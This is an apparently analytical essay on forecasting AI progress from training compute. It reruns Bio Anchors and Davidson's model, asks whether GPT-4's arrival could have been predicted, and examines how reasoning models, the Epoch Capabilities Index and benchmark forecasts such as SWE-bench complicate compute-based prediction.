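| Actual, Crox | 4× to 5× | 3× | about 12× |
| Expected, Alexander | 2.8× (implied) | 1.3× | 3.6× |
| Expected, Crox | about 2× | about 1.25× | about 2.5× |

The two figures for actual growth are easy to reconcile. Both use 3× for efficiency, and Crox's estimate of compute growth is slightly higher. (Epoch AI's current figure for the largest language models, 5×, would give 15×.)

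The expected figures differ more. Alexander's review treats Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts as one, and gives 3.6× for both their expected growth in effective compute and the actual growth in physical compute. One of these figures could be an error, but both could be correct, since compute growth of 2.8× and efficiency growth of 1.3× multiply to about 3.6×.

For Davidson's model, 2.5× is the safer figure because it follows from the settings. Under them, compute grows 1.19 × 1.55 × 1.03 = 1.9× a year and efficiency grows about 1.23×, for a combined 2.3×. Population growth and slowly improving hardware account for the difference between 2.3× and 2.5×.

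On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall by Alexander's figures, but only a little over half by Crox's, because Davidson's settings also underestimated compute growth.

Either error compounds quickly over the roughly twelve orders of magnitude that Alexander says these forecasts had to cover. Growth of 3.6× a year would take 22 years to cover them, and growth of 10.7× a year would take 12.

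### Rerunning Davidson's model

Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model to see how the date of full automation would change. In the model, full automation is the point when AI could do every task people did in 2020, at a competitive cost and after no more than a year of preparation.

| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | around 2040 |
| Growth rates | late 2034 |
| Share of work AI can already do | 2032 |
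| Both | late 2028 |
| Both, average of three scenarios | around 2030 |

Changing the growth rates alone therefore moves the date by five or six years. According to Alexander's review, Epoch AI's numbers bring the model's forecast to 2030, but that result also depends on the other change.

For that change, Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them. From Crox's starting point, full automation takes about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, compared with 10^36 in the original.

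The 2.5% figure is mostly a judgement. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable and that the true value could lie outside that range. Two of the three scenarios assume that growth in compute and efficiency will slow, which is why their average is later than 2028.

### Were the anchors the real problem?

Lowering the compute requirement alone moved the date by eight years, more than correcting the growth rates did. This fits the long-standing criticism that the anchors were the weak part of Bio Anchors.

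Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected the method soon after the report came out. He didn't think the computation in a brain or in evolution was a useful guide to what an AI system would need. He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He gave even odds on 2030 in a bet, though not entirely seriously.

Other critics argue that a rough estimate can be useful even if its inputs are inaccurate, as long as each input has a real connection to the answer. If a calculation multiplies five guesses and each is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about five, which can still be useful. But the evolution anchor consists almost entirely of computation by nematode worms, and it is hard to see how that is relevant to training a neural network. Averaging it with other anchors doesn't fix this problem.

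Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, hardly changes the forecast. The critics answer that if a method produces absurd values at both ends, there is little reason to trust the value in the middle without independent support.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms of the report but still found its anchors useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. The early limit now looks doubtful because, according to Alexander, the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

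That comparison is between two forecasts, since transformative AI has not arrived. Researchers can't yet check the compute requirement against data, but they can check the growth rates, and Cotra's rate for algorithmic progress was clearly too low.

Both can be checked with GPT-4. Here, the equivalent of an anchor is the compute needed to score 86.4% on MMLU. A forecaster at the end of 2020 had to estimate that compute from four GPT-3 models, three of which scored at chance. Knowing the exact rate of algorithmic progress would not have given the forecaster this compute figure.

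## Would a forecaster in 2019 have dated GPT-4 correctly?

A forecaster using only work published by the end of 2019 could not have dated GPT-4 correctly. They could have read from the compute table when a training run of GPT-4's size would take place, but nothing published by then connected that much compute to GPT-4's abilities. Simple extrapolations from the results available at the end of 2020 give a date between late 2022 and late 2025 for a model reaching GPT-4's MMLU score. By spring 2022, the range had narrowed to between August 2022 and spring 2024.

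### End of 2019: four sizes of GPT-2

Radford and colleagues tested four models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained all four on the same text, so the largest took only about 13 times as much compute to train as the smallest. The forecaster has to extend the curves by another factor of 10,000 in compute to reach GPT-4. Most of the tests gave the models no worked examples, but the prompts for translation and question answering did.

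| Task | Largest GPT-2 | Trivial baseline | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing nouns in children's books | 93.3% | 10% (guessing) | 85.7% |
| LAMBADA | 63.2% | – | 59.2% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 4.1% | 1.0% (commonest answer to each type of question) | 30–50% |
| Summarising news | 21.4 | 21.0 (three random sentences) | 32.8 |
| French to English | 11.5 | – | 33.5 |
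| English to French | 5 | slightly above 5 (word-by-word substitution) | – |

The scores for summaries and translations measure overlap with a text that a person wrote.

LAMBADA is the most promising of these for a fit, because its scores are far from both 0% and 100%. A straight line through the four scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, gives an impossible 126% at GPT-4's compute, and an S-curve gives 96%. GPT-4 scored only 78.6% when Zheng and colleagues tested it, apparently because it had trouble with the format. Gains across the four earlier models were also slowing, from about 20 points per tenfold increase in size between the two smallest to 10 points between the two largest. The scoring method mattered as much as model size. GPT-2 scored only 52.7% until Radford and colleagues blocked very common words, which rarely end a sentence.

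On factual questions, the forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. The largest model answered 5.3 times as many correctly as the smallest, which must therefore have scored about 0.8%, below the trivial baseline. A straight line through these two scores gives 16% at GPT-4's compute and an S-curve gives 95%. GPT-4 scored 48.4%. (Alec Radford, who tried 100 of the questions himself, got 14 right.)

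The summarisation score was too close to the baseline to fit a curve to. GPT-2's translation scores are a poor guide to a later model with more French to learn from, because OpenAI had deliberately removed foreign-language pages from the training data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. The largest model did slightly worse than the second-largest at filling in missing nouns, a task on which neither had much room to improve.

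Even a perfect LAMBADA forecast would not have given a date for GPT-4, because nobody knew what LAMBADA score would correspond to passing a bar exam. The forecaster could have predicted that a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-2's would finish in August 2022, with a loss perhaps 30% lower, and that many of the scores near the floor would rise. This forecast would have been useful, but it would not have described GPT-4-level ability.

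### End of 2020 and spring 2022: from scores to dates

By the end of 2020 the forecaster can use MMLU. The method is to extend GPT-3's scores until they reach GPT-4's 86.4%, read off the compute, and find the date when a language model first used that much. The simplest version draws a straight line through the two largest GPT-3 models, which had 13 billion and 175 billion parameters:

gain per tenfold increase in compute: (43.9 − 25) / log₁₀(175 / 13) = 16.7 points

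compute needed: (86.4 − 43.9) / 16.7 = 2.54 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3

compute still missing in August 2022: 2.54 − 1.80 = 0.74 orders of magnitude

If compute keeps growing fivefold per year (0.7 orders of magnitude) after GPT-4, closing that gap takes about 13 months, so the predicted date is autumn 2023.

The table repeats this calculation for other curves. The spring 2022 rows use the line relating loss to MMLU score, fitted to five models from GPT-J to PaLM. The last column adds an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year, the rate Hernandez and Brown published in 2020 for image classifiers.

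| Cutoff | Curve | Compute needed | Date | Date with efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | Two largest GPT-3 models | 1.1 × 10^26 | autumn 2023 | late 2022 |
| End of 2020 | All four GPT-3 models | 3.4 × 10^27 | late 2025 | mid-2024 |
| Spring 2022 | Loss with the printed Chinchilla constants | 1.5 × 10^25 | August 2022 | August 2022 |
| Spring 2022 | Loss with the constants re-estimated in 2024 | 3 × 10^26 | spring 2024 | late 2023 |

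Several of these dates fall between August 2022 and the end of 2023, so they count as on time. But the two rows for 2020 come from the same experiment, and their dates differ by two years only because one line includes two small models that scored at chance. The curved formula that Krajewski and colleagues later proposed widens the range further. With it, GPT-3's score gives August 2022 if the exponent is 0.5, early 2024 if it is 0.3 and 2032 if it is 0.1.

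The loss step adds little to this uncertainty. Replacing the law fitted to GPT-3 with the more cautious one that Finnveden used delays the date in the first row by about four months.

Finnveden's own judgement in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* implies later dates, but for the harder target of near-optimal scores on most of GPT-3's benchmarks. Finnveden's minimum compute for this target corresponds to spring 2024. The amount Finnveden thought would probably be enough corresponds to 2027 or 2028, or about a year and a half earlier with better software. Finnveden thought such a model could quite easily be adapted to customer service, research assistance and similar work, but would probably not automate most of the economy.

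### How far an error in compute moves the date

The sensitivity is a simple ratio:

error in years = error in required compute (OOM) / growth in compute (OOM per year)

If training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, misjudging the required compute by a factor of ten moves the predicted date by 1.4 years. From GPT-2's announcement to the end of GPT-4's training, compute for language models grew about 14-fold a year, or 1.15 orders of magnitude, which reduces the error to less than 11 months. Before 2012, when compute doubled every two years, the error would have been more than six years.

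Fast growth in training compute therefore makes forecast dates look more accurate than the reasoning behind them. PaLM, the largest published language model before GPT-4, used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Any estimate of the required compute between that figure and GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP gives the same date, August 2022. Estimates up to about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP still give a date before the end of 2023, so a forecaster's estimate could fall anywhere within a factor of about 70 and still give a date between August 2022 and the end of 2023.

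A forecaster who misjudges a change in training methods can get the date wrong by more than a year. When DeepMind published the Chinchilla results, a reader commenting on *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* estimated from the graphs that the results cut the compute needed for a given performance from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP. That would bring a milestone forward by almost three years. The re-estimated formula gives a reduction closer to fourfold at GPT-4's scale, which would bring it forward by about ten months.

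### The assumption that language models would get the compute

So far the forecaster has used a table of compute for language models. Using such a table would have been strange in 2019, because the largest training runs of 2018 and 2019 were for game-playing programs. AlphaGo Zero had used about 80 times as much compute as GPT-2. A forecaster who knew only how fast the largest runs would grow would also have had to guess which kind of AI system those runs would produce.

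Suppose language models had stayed a factor of 80 below the largest training runs, as GPT-2 was below AlphaGo Zero, and the largest runs had followed the path language models actually took. At fivefold growth a year, a language model would have reached GPT-4's compute in spring 2025, about 2.7 years later than one actually did. Labelling the figures as language-model compute therefore removes an error larger than most of those in the dated chain.

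A forecaster with the table also knows from the label that developers would find enough text and money to keep going. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of text, held a little under a trillion words. In 2020, Finnveden expected that developers could find at least ten times as much, but had no decisive argument that data wouldn't become a bottleneck. Funding was also in question, because the cost of a billion-dollar training run was within a factor of ten of all the investment OpenAI had received.

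A forecaster who followed OpenAI closely might have guessed where the compute would go, because the company had trained GPT-2 and said it expected more compute to help. That guess would have required a judgement about OpenAI's strategy, which can't be derived from a scaling law.

### Steinhardt's tournament

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley who had helped to create MMLU, paid forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each date. They had all the information available at the end of 2020 and another eight months of results, but no compute table.

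| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Low pay could partly explain the misses, since the average participant earned about $20 per question. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50%.

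Timing exaggerated the forecast error on MATH. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous published record was 6.9%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic a day earlier.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that some forecasters did better in the second round. In July 2022, Steinhardt's median forecast for MMLU a year later was about 82%, and GPT-4's score of 86.4% fell at the 66th percentile of that forecast. The Hypermind forecasters submitted theirs a month later and did much worse, with the true score far outside their range. Steinhardt had looked at the past rate of improvement on MMLU and at specific changes that might raise the score, without calculating a loss from compute. One such change, combining the strengths of two existing models, would alone have given 74.2%, which was above Hypermind's median.

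### Would correct compute figures have helped?

Extrapolating from training compute would have improved the MMLU forecast a little at best. PaLM, the largest language model by June 2022, had used eight times GPT-3's compute. At that compute, a line through the two largest GPT-3 models gives 59%, slightly better than the forecasters' 57% but well below the actual 67.5%. A line through all four gives 52%, which is worse. Chinchilla, which set the record in the tournament, had used less than twice GPT-3's compute. A forecaster who knew this would have expected about 47% from the more optimistic line. Chinchilla scored 20 points higher, probably in large part because DeepMind had trained a smaller model on much more text.

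For MATH, correct compute figures would have made the forecast worse. The benchmark has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, each requiring an exact final answer. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave the four sizes of GPT-2 extra training on mathematics, and the models scored 5.4%, 6.2%, 6.4% and 6.9%. They calculated that on this trend a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, and concluded that progress would require new algorithms. If compute grew fivefold a year and all the growth went into larger models, building one that size would take about 37 years, but a model passed 40% after 15 months.

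The same line predicts 12% for GPT-4. Extrapolating from two sizes of GPT-3, which scored 3.0% and 5.2% with a few examples in the prompt, gives about 9%. GPT-4 scored 42.5% with a single attempt at each problem, according to *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (2023). A computer science student who disliked mathematics got 8 of 20 problems right in an hour, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

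The 50.3% came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematical text. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, tested three sizes, which makes it possible to see how much each change contributed:

| Parameters | PaLM | After mathematical training | With voting over many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
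| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The extra training text came from scientific papers and from web pages with formulas, which Google processed to preserve the formulas. The largest model was trained on 26 billion tokens of this text, about 3% of what PaLM had already been trained on, yet its score almost quadrupled. Even the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM. The improvement doesn't seem to come from leaked problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the mathematical web pages for 100 of the problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved most confidently and found none of them, and changing the wording or numbers of 20 problems made no consistent difference.

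In voting, the model writes many solutions to a problem (64 for the largest Minerva), and the most common final answer counts as its answer. This helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually very few to get it right. Voting uses compute when the model answers, so a table of training compute doesn't include that compute.

Minerva also wrote out its reasoning before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2021 that this lowered accuracy, so a forecaster relying on their results would have expected no benefit. It is unclear how much this step added to Minerva's score, because the table doesn't include a version of Minerva that answers directly.

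Scale still mattered once the training data were suitable. After mathematical training, the largest Minerva model scored almost 20 points higher than the smallest, compared with a seven-point gap between the largest and smallest PaLM models. But a perfect forecast for June 2022 from compute alone would have been PaLM's 8.8%, which is lower than the tournament's forecasters predicted.

A larger set of forecasts, which Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting platform Metaculus in 2019, shows a similar pattern. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in compute. Taken at face value, this means that correcting their compute forecasts would have lowered their expectations of benchmark scores, which were already too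 low. But the compute questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers and the price of graphics chips, which are only loosely related to the size of training runs.

### The best case for yes and for no

The method is easier to defend if the forecast is made after 2019 and predicts averages across many tasks rather than scores on individual tests. Epoch AI found in backtests that such averages are moderately predictable from compute, and MMLU is close to one. Steinhardt attributes the improvement on MMLU from 2022 to 2023 mainly to larger models, as the method requires. A forecaster at the end of 2020 who drew a straight line through two published scores, without knowing about later methods, would have dated GPT-4 to autumn 2023. Adding the one well-known estimate of algorithmic progress moves the date only to late 2022. Most experts at the time did not expect such progress so soon,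 and the compute table would have corrected their views about budgets.

The case against a correct forecast starts with the same line, which relies on a single score above chance. An equally reasonable line through the same data gives late 2025. A forecast can get the date right even when its estimate of the required compute is wrong by a factor of nine. Forecasters made their largest recorded error on MATH, where they lacked information about training data and ways of answering, and better compute figures would have made that error larger. A forecaster given the table also learns that language models would receive the compute, which was one of the hardest things to know in 2019.

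I would not give the two cases equal weight for the question as posed.

The case against a correct forecast is much stronger for 2019, when there was no score to extrapolate and no way to recognise GPT-4's level in advance. By the end of 2020, the evidence supported a forecast that a model with roughly GPT-4's exam knowledge would arrive in the mid-2020s, give or take at least two years, with little idea of how well it would do at mathematics.

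## Does training compute still predict capability for reasoning models?

Training compute has become a much weaker guide to capability since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to work through a problem at length before answering. The compute used for next-token training still seems to set a fairly stable limit on scores on knowledge tests, but not on mathematics tests. Companies no longer publish how much of this compute they used for most leading models.

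### How scores came apart from loss

A reasoning model starts as a base model trained to predict the next token. Its developer then trains it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations or coding tasks with unit tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, the program grades them, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

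Scaling laws for pretraining predict a model's loss, which is its error in predicting human-written text. Reinforcement learning doesn't aim to reduce this loss, so a model's mathematics scores can improve while its loss on web pages stays the same or even rises. The loss still describes the base model, but it doesn't summarise what the model can do after reinforcement learning, so a scaling law can't predict that.

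The finished model also uses more compute for each answer. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time solves the problem 35% of the time. If it uses the extra compute to check its work and corrects half of its mistakes, each step is right 95% of the time and it solves the problem 60% of the time, with no further training.

Like Minerva's voting, this extra work isn't counted in training compute. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^16 FLOP to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning, a billionth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Yet the extra reasoning can improve results substantially. In December 2025 the maintainers of SWE-rebench, a benchmark of programming tasks, reported that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B solved nearly twice as many tasks in its high-effort reasoning mode as in its standard configuration. Both modes use the same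 parameters and therefore have the same training compute.

### Two trends in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring how much this changed the pace of progress requires a scale that covers both GPT-4 and its successors. No single benchmark covers that range, because it can't distinguish between models that all score close to 0% or 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Similarly, an examiner can put students who sat two different exams on one scale if some students sat both, because their results show which exam was harder.

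Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, α is 0.21, and raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, α is 0.08, and the same gain takes about 35 points.

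Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together from the benchmark scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150. The calculation uses no data on compute or release dates, so comparing the index with compute isn't circular.

Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting models of each kind:

| | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
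|---|---|---|
| First record | GPT-4, March 2023: 126.2 | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.6 |
| Latest record in the fit | GPT-4.5, February 2025: 137.6 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026: 162.5 |
| Models in the fit | 10 | 13 |
| Growth | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models grew about fivefold a year throughout the period, so the older line rises about nine points for every tenfold increase in compute. Extending that line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, which the older line would not reach until spring 2029.

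Part of the difference is a one-off jump. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3 and released it less than a month later, but R1 scored 139.7 and V3 133.1. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B on the same day. The version that reasons before answering scored 144.8, and the one that answers directly 139.0. Each gap is about a year's progress at the old rate.

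Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more formally by fitting eight types of curve to earlier data and comparing their predictions with later results. Progress had sped up on the ECI, on a combined mathematics index and on the length of programming tasks that AI agents can complete. Across these three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions, and the reasoning lines were two to three times as steep.

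Progress on WeirdML had not sped up. Its rules allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which may suit reasoning models less well. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data to compare with. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can mark the answers. Progress on work that is harder to mark may not have sped up as much.

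The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, put it in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with growth of about 8 points a year before then and 15 afterwards.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the broader objection that an ECI point has no fixed meaning, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 needn't equal the step from 115 to 130. On this view, the apparent acceleration could be an artefact of the benchmarks. This is a good reason not to say that AI is improving "twice as fast", but the older line's predictions for 2026 would still have been far too low when converted back into benchmark scores.

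### A better model from less training compute

GPT-5 is the clearest case of capability rising while training compute fell. It scored 12 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4.5, which was released just over five months earlier, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it very likely took less compute to train. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

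According to Epoch AI, until 2024 most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for next-token training as for post-training. Reasoning methods then made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large next-token budget. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the next-token compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of next-token training and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one with $200 million of next-token training and the same post-training budget. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold saving equals about 17 months of growth.

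This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 cheaply, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle was time. Reinforcement learning requires a big supply of good training problems and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been consistently better at programming. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run, though Epoch AI doubts this was decisive. All of this is an outside reconstruction based on estimated compute figures.

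GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern in which most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would have increased more than 50-fold over that period. The largest training runs did keep growing, but they often didn't produce the best models, so a forecaster using a table of the largest runs would often have been looking at the wrong models.

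Counting only the final training run also leaves out much of the compute used in development. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. There is also no agreed way to count the compute of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one.

Epoch AI expected training compute to start rising again because developers could increase compute for reasoning training about tenfold every four months only while it was a small part of the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but this prediction is hard to check. According to a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

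### Counting all research compute

One way to keep compute in the forecast is to count all the compute a company uses for research. Whitfill and colleagues do this for OpenAI and measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, found that time horizons for software tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

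Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. F can be any smooth function. In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, experiments improve the algorithms. The constants λ and β are both positive. λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

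If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute. Since time horizon and compute have both grown steadily, F must then be a power law, and

growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. For OpenAI the two growth rates were nearly equal, so ten times the research compute went with tasks about ten times as long. If the growth rate of compute halved, the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to 14.

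The researchers tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same methods. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how well each run balanced model size and data. They also applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, agents would succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend.

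Counting all research compute accounts for GPT-5 fairly well, because OpenAI's total rose while its final training run shrank. But the equations have no term for compute used at answer time, and neither model family used to test them consists of reasoning models. The equations can represent reasoning methods only as an increase in A. The model also assumes that a shortage of compute, not of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. It therefore excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI without more chips.

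The acceleration is a more direct problem because the derivation depends on steady growth. Epoch AI found that the time-horizon trend sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Unless research compute sped up too, c is not constant, and the predicted delays are probably too long.

### The best score for a given budget

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, from February 2026, uses only next-token compute but has the more modest aim of estimating the highest score developers can expect from a given compute budget, with whatever post-training they choose. It fits an S-curve to scores from thousands of open models, so that 98% of the scores at each level of compute should fall below the curve. It then checks whether a curve fitted to one period's models still holds for the next period's.

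The limits were stable from mid-2024 to early 2025 on four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The share of new models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of 98%. The limits also largely held for 2,400 more models released up to March 2026. The main exception was the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where the limit kept rising.

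The change is easiest to see in small models. Over the period covered, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These comparisons don't hold compute constant, because later models of this size may have trained on much more text. Still, they suggest that post-training can make a small model good at mathematics more easily than it can supply missing knowledge.

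The stability may partly come from the test format. The leaderboard behind the data scores the four stable benchmarks by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, so the model cannot reason before answering. The study also checked each curve only over the range of compute that neighbouring periods shared, and predicting a much larger model would mean going beyond that range.

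### A forecast for January 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted how well AI agents would do in January 2026. Its main benchmark was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. To solve one, an agent has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests.

The researchers first backtested six methods on 38 models. Predicting scores directly from compute was slightly more accurate than predicting them from release date. Release date did better when the method first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers, and then used that measure to predict scores. With the Chatbot Arena rating, the typical error was 9.5 points using release date and 19.7 points using compute. A plausible reason is that release date reflects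 better methods as well as more compute. The researchers had to use release dates for the real forecast because most leading developers no longer published their training compute.

The table compares their forecasts with the median answers from 421 people in a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. The results for the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's review of that survey. RE-Bench measures skill at machine-learning research, and a score of 1 matches human experts.

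| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, best agents | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, simple agent | 54% | – | 76.8% (February 2026) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), best agents | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 (five of seven tasks) |

The best agent solved 81% of the problems, below the forecast of 87%. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that leaving out reasoning compute might make their forecasts too low, but this one was too high.

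Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The date was off by only a few months. *SWE-bench Verified* by There's AI For That lists 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by insidejob lists 85% for GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, which would make the forecast even closer. It also lists 93.9% in April for Claude Mythos Preview, which was not yet generally available.

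Epoch AI could not fully explain why scores stopped near 81%. Faulty questions probably make up only 5% to 10% of the benchmark, and the many models it tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

The warning about reasoning was right for the simple agent, whose forecast Pimpale and colleagues fitted to runs with basic tools and no extra compute at answer time. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports 76.8% for the best model on a similar test, where every model had only a command line and most of the top ten ran in a high-reasoning mode. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that a simple agent would reach 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows one at 97% by September 2026. Vals AI's agent has different prompts and limits from the one in the forecast, so not all of the gap comes from better models.

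The forecast for the best agents probably did better on SWE-Bench because its data already included some of this effect. The strongest agents of early 2025 often used extra compute at answer time and prompts tailored to the benchmark. Far less such work had gone into Cybench and RE-Bench, and the forecasts for both benchmarks were too low.

### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, a square grid gives about 2n, and a rescaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n increases. For infinitely many values of n, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where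 δ is fixed and greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

No compute-to-score curve, from the Kaplan laws to the ECI, could have predicted when this result would come. OpenAI's announcement gives no training compute for the model, a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. Even with that figure, a forecaster would have had no score to extrapolate. Every attempt at an open problem scores zero until someone solves it, so the scores don't show how close a solution is. Nobody could have estimated the problem's difficulty, D in the ECI formula.

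Ordinary mathematics benchmarks were much easier to predict. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected a top score of 40% by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, and the best result was 40.7%. But we can't use any of the curves to convert a FrontierMath score into the chance of settling a particular conjecture.

The forecaster would also have had to know that the conjecture was false, since no amount of compute can disprove a true one. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Noga Alon writes that the common belief was that Erdős was right. That belief may have helped the model, because few people had spent long looking for a counterexample. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman told Scientific American that AI systems can explore difficult approaches for longer than people "without getting overwhelmed".

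The date a model first solves a particular problem also depends on how many times someone tries. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. OpenAI measured how its models' success rate on the unit distance problem changed with the compute used at answer time. A forecaster would have wanted this measurement, but OpenAI made it only after verifying the proof.

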